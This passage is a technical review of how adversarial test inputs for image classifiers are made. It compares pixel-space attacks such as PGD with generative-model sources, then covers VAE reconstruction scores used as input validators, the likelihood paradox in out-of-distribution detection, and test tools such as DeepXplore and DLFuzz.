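# Adversarial test inputs from generative models, compared with pixel-space attacks

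## Pixel-space attacks, valid inputs and generative models

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers usually evaluate it on a test set, which consists of labelled images kept out of training. A classifier that scores well may still make errors in use, because the test set is only a sample of the images it will meet. To look for errors the test set misses, researchers write test generators, programs that produce inputs meant to make a model fail. Some test generators start from a real image and change its pixels. Others take their images from a generative model, a network that has learned from the training images how to produce similar new ones.

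Most of the experiments in this area use one of four public collections of labelled images:

- MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, each digit centred on a black background.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): some 600,000 colour images of single digits from photographs of house-number plates, 32 by 32 pixels, occasionally with a neighbouring digit in the frame.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs, also 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.
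- ImageNet: in its common version, more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, from animals to pizza.

### Changing the pixels of a real image

An adversarial example, in the original sense, is an input that differs very slightly from one the classifier gets right, and that the classifier gets wrong. The term for deep networks comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would push it to a chosen wrong label $l$:

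$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the L2 norm $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared changes. The attack succeeded on every network and sample tried, with changes a viewer can hardly see. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Researchers are still working out why this happens, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

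Later work mostly turns the problem round. It fixes how large the change may be and then looks for the most damaging change of that size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and the loss $L$ is the measure of error that training tries to make small. $S$ is the set of permitted changes. Usually it is an L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which means that no pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$. An L2 ball caps the L2 norm instead, so that a few pixels may change a good deal if the others hardly move. A pixel-space attack is any search of this kind, one that changes pixel values directly and usually stays within a small distance of a real image.

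The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point inside the ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel this gives the direction, brighter or darker, that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project back into the ball: any pixel now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value returns to the limit.
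5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the budget of steps runs out, then perhaps start again from another random point.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

(The method climbs the loss, so it is "descent" only on the loss with its sign reversed.) The older fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from $x$ itself. One step is often enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a simple one-layer classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the resulting images. Goodfellow and colleagues offer an explanation based on a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction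 shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny.

PGD searches more thoroughly, and there is some reason to trust it as a benchmark. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Both the finding and the conjecture apply only to inputs inside the perturbation ball.

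### A new input has no label

To call an output wrong, a tester has to know the right one. Software engineers call the difficulty of knowing it the oracle problem. People have labelled the images in a test set, but a newly generated image has no label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes the usual workaround, which is to change a seed image with a known label slightly and assume that the label still holds. Goodfellow and colleagues, who used adversarial examples as extra training data, described the same shortcut as replacing the human labeller with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

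The radius of the ball limits the attack and also determines which images are assumed to keep the original's label. This assumption is well supported for very small radii, because an 8-bit image discards all differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so no sensible labelling could depend on them. On MNIST the radius can be far larger, because each pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that people read the digits without difficulty after changes of 0.25. Neither argument fixes a radius for photographs of cats and dogs. In practice, the radius is chosen by judgement for a particular dataset. Mądry and colleagues treat the L-infinity ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and say that better notions of similarity are needed.

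Generators that modify labelled images explore only the regions around those images and leave large parts of the input space untested, as Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*.

### Most of image space is meaningless

Searching further from the seeds is not enough, because almost all the images there are meaningless. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are $256^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{1888}$. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) observe in *SINVAD* that most of these look like television static rather than digits. Giving the search a goal does not solve this by itself. They started from random pixels and changed one value at a time, aiming for a chosen degree of unfamiliarity in the classifier's internal activations. The search came close to its target,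 but the resulting image had no visible structure.

A classifier also has no check for invalid inputs, as Riccio and Tonella point out, whereas a square-root function can reject negative numbers. A network trained on pictures of animals will return the name of an animal even when the input is a picture of a car. It may do so with high confidence. Kang and colleagues cite a noise image that a network confidently classifies as a cheetah.

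Meaningful images are commonly pictured as lying on the data manifold, a small, lower-dimensional part of image space on or near which real data are assumed to lie. The intuition is that real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset where this is true by construction. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. Each image has 784 pixels, but the letter, the font and a few transformation settings determine all of them. Changing those settings moves the image along the manifold, while changing a single background pixel moves it off the manifold.

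Nobody has such a recipe for handwriting or photographs. The manifold is then an assumption, and saying that a particular image lies on it requires some approximation, such as a generative model or the nearest training images. The term "manifold assumption" is often also used for a different claim, that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. This second claim can be false even if the first is true. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary pixel-space attacks do leave the manifold, but that on-manifold adversarial examples also exist. These are inputs on the manifold that the model misclassifies although their true label is unchanged.

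### Four properties of a test image

Papers on test generation use "valid", "realistic" and "in-distribution" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. But an image can have any one of these properties and lack another, and label preservation is separate from all three.

An image is *in-distribution* if the process behind the training data produces images of that kind with non-negligible probability. If an SVHN photograph shows a number plate too blurred for anyone to read, the image is in-distribution because that process produced it, but it is useless as a test because no label for it can be justified.

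An image is *valid* if a person can confidently assign it a label from the task. This definition comes from Riccio and Tonella, whose experiments include clear examples of valid images without the first property. The test generator DeepJanus redraws SVHN digits as black-and-white outlines, which look nothing like colour photographs of house numbers. Two automatic validators (programs that classify test inputs as valid or invalid) were trained on SVHN. One accepted 1 of 100 images and the other accepted none. Among the images on which two human assessors agreed, they judged 61% to be readable house numbers.

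*Realistic* is the vaguest of the terms. It roughly means that an image looks as if it came from the world and not from a computer. A sharp photograph of a car is realistic, but it is an invalid input for an animal classifier. An unrealistic image can also be valid. Riccio and Tonella mention a digitally altered picture of a dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that anyone would still recognise as an animal.

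*Label preservation* means that a changed image still has the true label of the image or class it started from. If a pixel-space attack turns the black background of an MNIST 5 slightly grey, the image is still a 5, so it has kept its label, but it is not in-distribution, because MNIST backgrounds are black. If a generator alters an SVHN 5 until it shows a clean, plausible 1, the image is valid and may well be in-distribution and realistic, but it has lost its label. A classifier that answers "1" is then right, and the test's expected label of 5 is wrong. The same can happen on the manifold itself, which Stutz and colleagues illustrate with a 5 that moves along the manifold until it is more likely to be a 6. They therefore require that the original label $y$ of an on-manifold adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ remain the most probable one under the true data distribution, so that $p(y|\tilde{x})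 > p(y'|\tilde{x})$ for every other label $y'$.

A *true failure* is a misclassified input that is valid and has kept its label. It does not have to be in-distribution, although a tester may reasonably want that too, since failures on likely inputs will do more harm in use.

Current work still conflates these notions. *TestifAI* (2026) scores altered images by Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how far one set of images lies from another in a neural network's feature space. It uses this one number to measure both realism and distance from the unaltered data, and as a proxy for validity. That may be harmless for the blurs and rotations of an ordinary robustness test, but it would presumably penalise the black-and-white house numbers, which people can read. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes generative methods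 in general as producing new, in-distribution test cases. Such methods aim to do this, but whether a given image is new and in-distribution is an empirical question.

### How the generative models work

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder takes an image $x$ and returns a probability distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ over short vectors of numbers $z$, called latent codes. This distribution is usually a Gaussian, and the encoder outputs its mean and spread. The decoder takes a code and returns a distribution $p_\theta(x|z)$ over images, in effect a guess at each pixel with a degree of uncertainty. The space of codes, called the latent space, has a prior $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian, which specifies in advance how codes should be distributed overall.

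Training maximises, over the images in the training set,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x|z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term measures reconstruction, by how much probability the decoder gives to the original image when it decodes a code drawn from the encoder's distribution for that image. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are the same. It penalizes the encoder for using codes that are unlikely under the prior. With the first term alone, the encoder could scatter its codes anywhere and leave gaps between them where the decoder has not been trained. The KL term draws the codes together around zero. This makes the model usable as a generator, because a random code drawn from the prior then has a fair chance of decoding to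 something that resembles the training data.

The quantity $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is a lower bound on $\log p_\theta(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. The gap between them is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of codes given the image, which is generally intractable. The bound applies to the image's probability under the VAE, which may not match the real distribution of images.

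A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder in its basic form and assigns no explicit probability to an image. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image came from the training data:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

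They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In theory, the game ends when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs one half for every input. In practice, the generator may map many different noise vectors to the same few images, which is called mode collapse. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, write that GANs produce better-looking images but tend to miss parts of the data, while VAEs give more dispersed samples and are better models of probability. In testing, a generator will find no failures in the parts of the data it misses. Many test generators use conditional GANs, which take a class label along with the noise, so that each image comes with an intended label.

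Diffusion models go back to *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015) and took their modern form with Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. A fixed process adds a little Gaussian noise to an image at each of 1,000 steps, until nothing of the image is left. The noisy image at step $t$ can be written down directly as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

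where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Training picks a random image, step and noise sample, shows the network the noisy image, and penalises the squared error in its estimate of $\epsilon$. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and removes a part of the estimated noise at each step. The noise vector has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, so this kind of latent space is not a compressed one. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) saves much of the computation by running the process in the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model with this design, also takes a written prompt, and a tester can name the intended class there.

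### Filter and source

Testers can use a generative model in two ways. One is to filter inputs from another source, such as a pixel-space attack. A VAE reconstructs images less well when they are unlike its training data, so a validator can reject inputs that score too low. One such score is reconstruction probability, the average log-probability that the decoder gives an input after encoding. These scores measure how similar an input is to the training data, so they measure validity only indirectly. On ImageNet, both of Riccio and Tonella's VAE validators accepted all 20 images from a GAN-based generator. The two human assessors agreed with each other on only ten of these images, and they judged that four of those ten, which were patchworks of familiar textures, showed no real-world object.

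Generative models can also supply the test inputs. The tester searches the latent space for codes whose decoded images the classifier gets wrong. When Kang and colleagues repeated their search for an unfamiliar image over the codes of a VAE, the result looked like a digit rather than static. More recently, Weissl and colleagues kept a pretrained diffusion model unchanged and trained a small added network from scratch for each test case, adjusting it until the generated image made the classifier fail. None of these methods requires the image to stay within a small pixel distance of a real one, so the tester loses the usual reason for believing that the label still holds.

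## Scoring an input by how well a VAE reconstructs it

Reconstruction probability began as a general anomaly score. An and Cho (2015) applied it to network intrusions as well as images in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, training the VAE only on normal data.

### Reconstruction probability and three similar quantities

Scoring an image $x$ takes four steps:

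1. The encoder takes $x$ and returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian over latent codes.
2. The program draws $L$ codes $z_1, \dots, z_L$ from that Gaussian.
3. For each code, the decoder returns a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for every pixel $i$.
4. The program computes the log-density of the original image under these pixel-wise Gaussians and averages it over the $L$ codes.

Written out, the score is

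$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x|z)\right] \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_i \left[-\frac{(x_i-\mu_i(z_l))^2}{2\,\sigma_i(z_l)^2} - \frac{1}{2}\log\left(2\pi\sigma_i(z_l)^2\right)\right]$$

An and Cho's text defines the score as the expected log-density, as above, but their pseudocode averages the densities themselves. A single sampled code that happens to reconstruct the input well can then dominate the average.

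Despite its name, $R(x)$ measures probability density, not probability, so a threshold on it doesn't mean the same thing for all data. An and Cho argue that such a threshold is objective because 1% means 1% for any data, but this is true only of probabilities. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that a density becomes a probability only after integration over some region. A density also depends on the units. If a tester stores MNIST pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and rescales the decoder to match, every image's score falls by $784 \times \log 255$, or about 4,300 nats (units of natural logarithm), though the pictures are the same.

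Three other quantities are easy to confuse with $R(x)$. One is the marginal likelihood, $\log p_\theta(x) = \log \int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$, which includes every code that could have produced the image and weights each by its prior probability. $R(x)$ uses only the codes that the encoder proposes for this image and does not weight them by prior probability.

The training bound $\mathcal{L}(x)$ does ask, through its KL term. Reconstruction probability is that bound without the penalty:

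$$R(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) + D_{KL}\left(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

An unlikely code therefore does not lower $R(x)$. Suppose the encoder places an odd image eight standard deviations from the centre of the prior along one latent dimension, with a standard deviation of 1. This lowers the bound by $8^2/2 = 32$ nats but leaves $R(x)$ unchanged. If the decoder can reproduce the image from that remote code, the image gets a good score, even if no training image had a code in that area. Unlike the bound, $R(x)$ can also exceed $\log p_\theta(x)$.

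Plain reconstruction error is the distance between the image and its reconstruction, such as the sum of squared pixel differences. With a single code and one fixed variance for all pixels, $R(x)$ is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so the two scores rank images identically. They differ once the decoder learns a variance for each pixel. Pixels at the edge of a pen stroke vary a lot between writers, so the decoder can give them a large $\sigma$, and a mismatch there lowers $R(x)$ only slightly. A corner pixel that is always black gets a small $\sigma$, so the same mismatch lowers $R(x)$ much more.

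An and Cho tested reconstruction probability by leaving one MNIST digit at a time out of training and treating it as the anomaly. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal image. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The VAE with reconstruction probability beat an ordinary autoencoder with reconstruction error on nine of the ten digits, by at most 0.09. The two networks also differed in their layers and training, so the improvement may not be due to the score alone.

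### What a grey background costs

Take an MNIST digit with pixel values from 0 to 1, and suppose the decoder returns a black background with $\sigma = 0.1$. Now raise 600 background pixels from 0 to 0.1, and assume that the reconstruction stays black. Each of these pixels lowers the score by

$$\frac{0.1^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 0.5 \text{ nats}$$

so the whole image loses 300 nats, and its density falls by a factor of about $10^{130}$. A person sees a digit on dark grey instead of black and reads it as before.

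With the same $\sigma$, a white pixel where the decoder expected black adds $1/0.02 = 50$ nats of reconstruction error. Six such pixels also add up to 300 nats, and they make a short pen stroke, which might be enough to close a gap and turn one digit into another. This change gets the same score as the harmless one because the score depends only on the total. Small differences add up over hundreds of pixels in this score, much as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account of adversarial examples.

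A real decoder may penalize a grey background more heavily, because MNIST backgrounds are black in nearly every training image and the decoder can learn a much smaller $\sigma$ there. At $\sigma = 0.02$, the grey background lowers the log-likelihood by 7,500 nats. Riccio and Tonella found this effect in practice. Their validators rejected many digits from pixel-changing test generators because the backgrounds were no longer fully black, although people could read most of the digits.

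### Where to put the threshold

A validator has to turn this numeric score into a yes-or-no decision, and the two best-known validators for test inputs do so in different ways.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a second dataset as a stand-in for invalid inputs. This dataset should have the same image size as the training data and share no categories with it. They paired MNIST with Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN with CIFAR-10. They computed the reconstruction probability of every image in both sets, tried a range of thresholds, and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected images that are invalid) and recall (the share of invalid images that the validator rejects).

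The best threshold for MNIST had an F-measure of 0.99. It rejected 0.3% of the digits and accepted 1.4% of the pictures of clothes. For SVHN, the best threshold had an F-measure of 0.94, rejecting 2.4% of the house numbers and accepting 6.2% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Dola and colleagues also chose the SVHN network for its F-measure, so the 0.94 may be slightly too high.

These results are good for separating digits from shirts, but a tester needs the validator to classify damaged or distorted digits, which are much closer to the training data than any shirt is. If the digits score far above the clothes, many thresholds between them will give nearly the same F-measure but classify a distorted digit differently. The F-measure also depends on how many images come from each set, and nobody knows in advance what share of a generator's output will be invalid.

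SelfOracle does without a second dataset. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built it to warn a self-driving car that conditions had become unfamiliar. It scores a camera image by plain reconstruction error, the squared difference averaged over all pixels and colour channels. If the error at each pixel is roughly Gaussian, with a variance that depends on the pixel, the total roughly follows a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers. SelfOracle fits the curve's shape $\alpha$ and rate $\beta$ to the errors on normal driving images by maximum likelihood. The tester then picks an acceptable false-alarm rate $\epsilon$, and the threshold is the point with a share $\epsilon$ of the curve above it:

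$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted Gamma. On one driving dataset the fit gave $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$, which means an average error of about 0.038. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ the threshold comes to about 0.065.

Stocco and Calzana checked the method in a driving simulator with three driving networks. For one of them, the VAE version raised false alarms in 4.2% of normal stretches of driving when $\epsilon$ was 5%, and in 0.3% when it was 1%. Both rates were somewhat below $\epsilon$. They are not rates for single images, because SelfOracle smooths the errors over successive frames before comparing them with the threshold. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 1% also reduced the share of crashes and road departures that SelfOracle anticipated in rain, fog, snow or darkness, from 76% to 55%.

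The Gamma method controls how many normal images the validator rejects, but doesn't measure how many invalid ones it accepts. It also relies on the far tail of the fitted curve. Riccio and Tonella, who adapted SelfOracle to image classifiers, set $\epsilon$ to 0.01%. Of MNIST's 60,000 training images, that leaves six beyond the threshold, so the threshold's position depends heavily on whether the errors follow a Gamma distribution.

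The choice of validator can change how many images in a test suite count as valid. Riccio and Tonella gave SelfOracle and Dola and colleagues' validator the same 100 SVHN images from DeepXplore, a test generator that changes pixels. SelfOracle accepted 99. Dola and colleagues' validator accepted 51, because the other 49 fell on the CIFAR-10 side of its threshold. The validators differ in both score and threshold, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

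### Unfamiliar images with better scores than the training data

All of this assumes that unfamiliar images score lower than familiar ones, which was not true of the digit 1 in An and Cho's experiment. When the VAE had never seen a 1, its AUROC for detecting 1s was 0.136, far worse than guessing. About six times out of seven, a 1 scored as more normal than a digit of a kind the VAE had trained on. An and Cho attribute this to the fact that a 1 is a single vertical stroke, and the VAE had learned vertical strokes from 4s, 7s and 9s.

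Nalisnick and colleagues showed that the problem is much more general. They worked mainly with Glow, a normalizing flow. This type of generative model turns an image into a noise vector of the same size through a series of invertible steps, so it can compute the image's likelihood exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. The table shows the average likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

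| Glow trained on | Test images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A colour image of this size has 3,072 pixel values, so the average SVHN house number is about 3,300 bits more likely than the average CIFAR-10 test image. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is higher, so a few outliers do not explain the gap. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models did not help, and the gap was there throughout training. It also appeared in VAEs and in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. An image of one constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

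The effect does not occur in reverse, since a Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. For this reason, Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN for their study and avoided training on CIFAR-10. Their high F-measures therefore come from the favourable direction, and a tester who wants a validator for photographs cannot assume similar scores.

Nalisnick and colleagues measured likelihood, not $R(x)$, so their result does not necessarily apply to $R(x)$. But the 1s in An and Cho's experiment are direct evidence that reconstruction probability has a similar weakness. An image with little in it is easy to reconstruct, whether or not it belongs to the task.

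### Explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to variance. They approximate the log-likelihood near the average image by a quadratic function. Under this approximation, if two datasets have about the same average image, the one whose pixels vary less gets the higher likelihood. In one dimension, for example, data with mean 0 and variance 0.25 score on average 0.375 nats higher under a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 than data from the Gaussian itself, because they stay nearer its peak. Over 3,072 independent dimensions this would come to more than 1,100 nats. SVHN has roughly the same average image as CIFAR-10 and smaller variance, so they say it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Consistent with this, moving all pixel values closer to mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets. The derivation is crude and cleanest for a restricted kind of flow, but it correctly predicts which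 dataset gets the higher likelihood.

Others emphasize image complexity. Matsubara, Hama and colleagues observed in *Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity* (2018) that a probabilistic model gives complex images low likelihoods whether or not they are anomalous, and so misses small defects in simple objects. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites later work by Serrà and colleagues, who found that likelihood closely tracks how much an image compresses as a PNG file.

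A third explanation is that an unfamiliar image may have a high likelihood because it lies nearer the peak of the density than the training images do. The region around the peak can have a high density but contain very little of the probability mass. A standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but nearly all samples from it lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$, in a region called the typical set. For $d = 3072$ that distance is about 55, and the density at the origin is about $e^{1536}$ times that of an ordinary sample, although the origin is quite unlike anything the distribution produces. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, adds that an unfamiliar image gets a high likelihood in this way when it is closer to the peak in directions where the training data hardly vary, because these directions dominate the likelihood.

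Kamkari and colleagues, whom Bomatter and colleagues also cite, give a geometric explanation. The model's density can be very high on a thin, low-dimensional region, but that region has so little volume that the model would almost never generate an image from it.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with the typical-set account, again according to Bomatter and colleagues, and blame errors in the trained model. An identity helps to show what is at stake. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on a decomposition of this kind by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For training distribution $P$, outlier distribution $Q$ and model $p_\theta$,

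$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \left[H(Q) - H(P)\right] + \left[D_{KL}(Q\|p_\theta) - D_{KL}(P\|p_\theta)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is low for datasets of simple, similar images. A detector works only if the left side is positive. If the outliers have much lower entropy than the training data, the first bracket is strongly negative and can outweigh the second, even when the model fits $P$ well. This restates the complexity explanation. But if the true distribution $P$ gives house numbers no density, a perfect model would give them none either, so $D_{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)$ would be infinite and the failure could not occur. On that assumption, the error arises because the model is imperfect, and low entropy explains why it favours simple images.

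### Corrections, and where they stand in 2026

Most of the proposed corrections keep the likelihood and adjust it:

- The typicality test measures how far an image's negative log-likelihood lies from the training average, so that a score can be suspiciously good as well as suspiciously bad.
- The complexity correction takes the image's compressed size into account, so that a plain image no longer gains from being plain.
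- Likelihood ratios divide by the likelihood under a second, "background" model, which is meant to cancel features common to all images.
- Likelihood regret fine-tunes the generative model on the one image under test and measures how much its likelihood improves.
- WAIC trains several models and subtracts the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean, as a penalty for disagreement.
- DoSE computes several statistics for each image, likelihood among them, and checks how common each value is in the training data.

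Some of them do well on the original failure, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists an AUROC of 0.93 for likelihood ratios. Newer results from Bomatter and colleagues suggest that this success does not transfer reliably to other pairs of datasets. They trained modern flows on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and tested each against the other two. The last column shows their own method, which runs the flow backwards to turn an image into noise, then tests whether the noise values are independent and follow a standard Gaussian.

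| Trained on, tested against | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Complexity | WAIC | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
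| CelebA, SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

The complexity correction fixes the CIFAR-10 versus SVHN comparison but does worse than raw likelihood on both CelebA rows. The typicality test wrongly ranks some genuine CIFAR-10 photographs, those with plain backgrounds and very high likelihoods, as the most anomalous images of all.

Bomatter and colleagues also applied 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, which is closer to the task of validating test inputs. Raw likelihood detected added Gaussian noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC was only 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for changed contrast, because these altered images usually had higher likelihoods than the originals. A filter based on likelihood would therefore remove noisy test images but keep blurred ones. The noise test averaged 0.85 over all the corruptions, against 0.59 for likelihood. It works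 less well on large areas of constant colour, which the flow fails to turn into proper Gaussian noise even for images from the training distribution. This could be a problem for MNIST, where most of every image is constant black.

Work on corrections continues. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* reports that its entropy-based method restored the expected ordering on all ten dataset pairs tested. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that the usual corrections still reduce everything a generative model has learned to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods from every node of the model, but it judges images in batches, whereas a test validator must judge them one at a time.

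Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that better density models will solve the problem. A detector should estimate the probability that an image is an outlier, given the image. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio $p(x|\text{outlier})/p(x)$, and a generative model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In their simplest example, normal data come from a Gaussian centred on 0 and outliers from one centred on 2. A correct model of the normal data gives $-2$ and $2$ the same density, though $2$ is far more likely to be an outlier. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks points in the best possible order for detecting these outliers. Similarly, when they made a density model of ImageNet features fit worse, its detection of outliers steadily improved. A Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator,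 also failed as a detector when they used its training loss as the score.

The denominator alone is enough if outliers are uniformly distributed, because the numerator is then the same for every image. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the optimal score in this case. Images distributed uniformly in pixel space look like television static, which likelihood detects well. But a test generator's invalid outputs are mostly distorted or half-recognisable pictures, and to detect those a tester also needs some information about the numerator. Dola and colleagues' anomaly dataset provides a little of this information, but they use it only to set the threshold. They still rank the images with a model trained only on valid ones.

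## Adding the reconstruction score to pixel-space test generation

A reconstruction score can be used to filter a tool's finished output. It can also be built into the search, so that the tool produces fewer low-scoring inputs. Dola and colleagues did both, first running their MNIST and SVHN validators on the output of three existing tools and then building the VAE into one of those tools.

They call tests that score below the threshold invalid, but the score measures validity only indirectly, so "rejected" and "accepted" are safer words.

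### DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic

All three tools change pixels in real images and are designed to activate as many of the network's neurons as possible, on the theory that errors may go undetected in neurons that stay inactive during testing.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, compare several networks trained for the same task. The tool takes an unlabelled image that every network assigns to class $c$, picks one network $F_j$ at random, and changes the image by gradient ascent on

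$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet. The search pushes one network away from $c$ while the others stay with it. Once they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the tester needs no label. (This assumes that the image still has a right answer.) DeepXplore has no limit on pixel distance and instead restricts the kind of change:

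- Lighting: all pixels get brighter or darker by the same amount.
- Occlusion: only the pixels inside one small rectangle change.
- Blackout: several tiny patches get darker, like dirt on a camera lens.

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one network. It pushes the image towards the classes that the network ranks just below its first choice, and towards activating a few selected neurons. It keeps the L2 distance from the original very small and counts any change of label as an error. The researchers looked at all 366 images it produced and found none that had changed identity.

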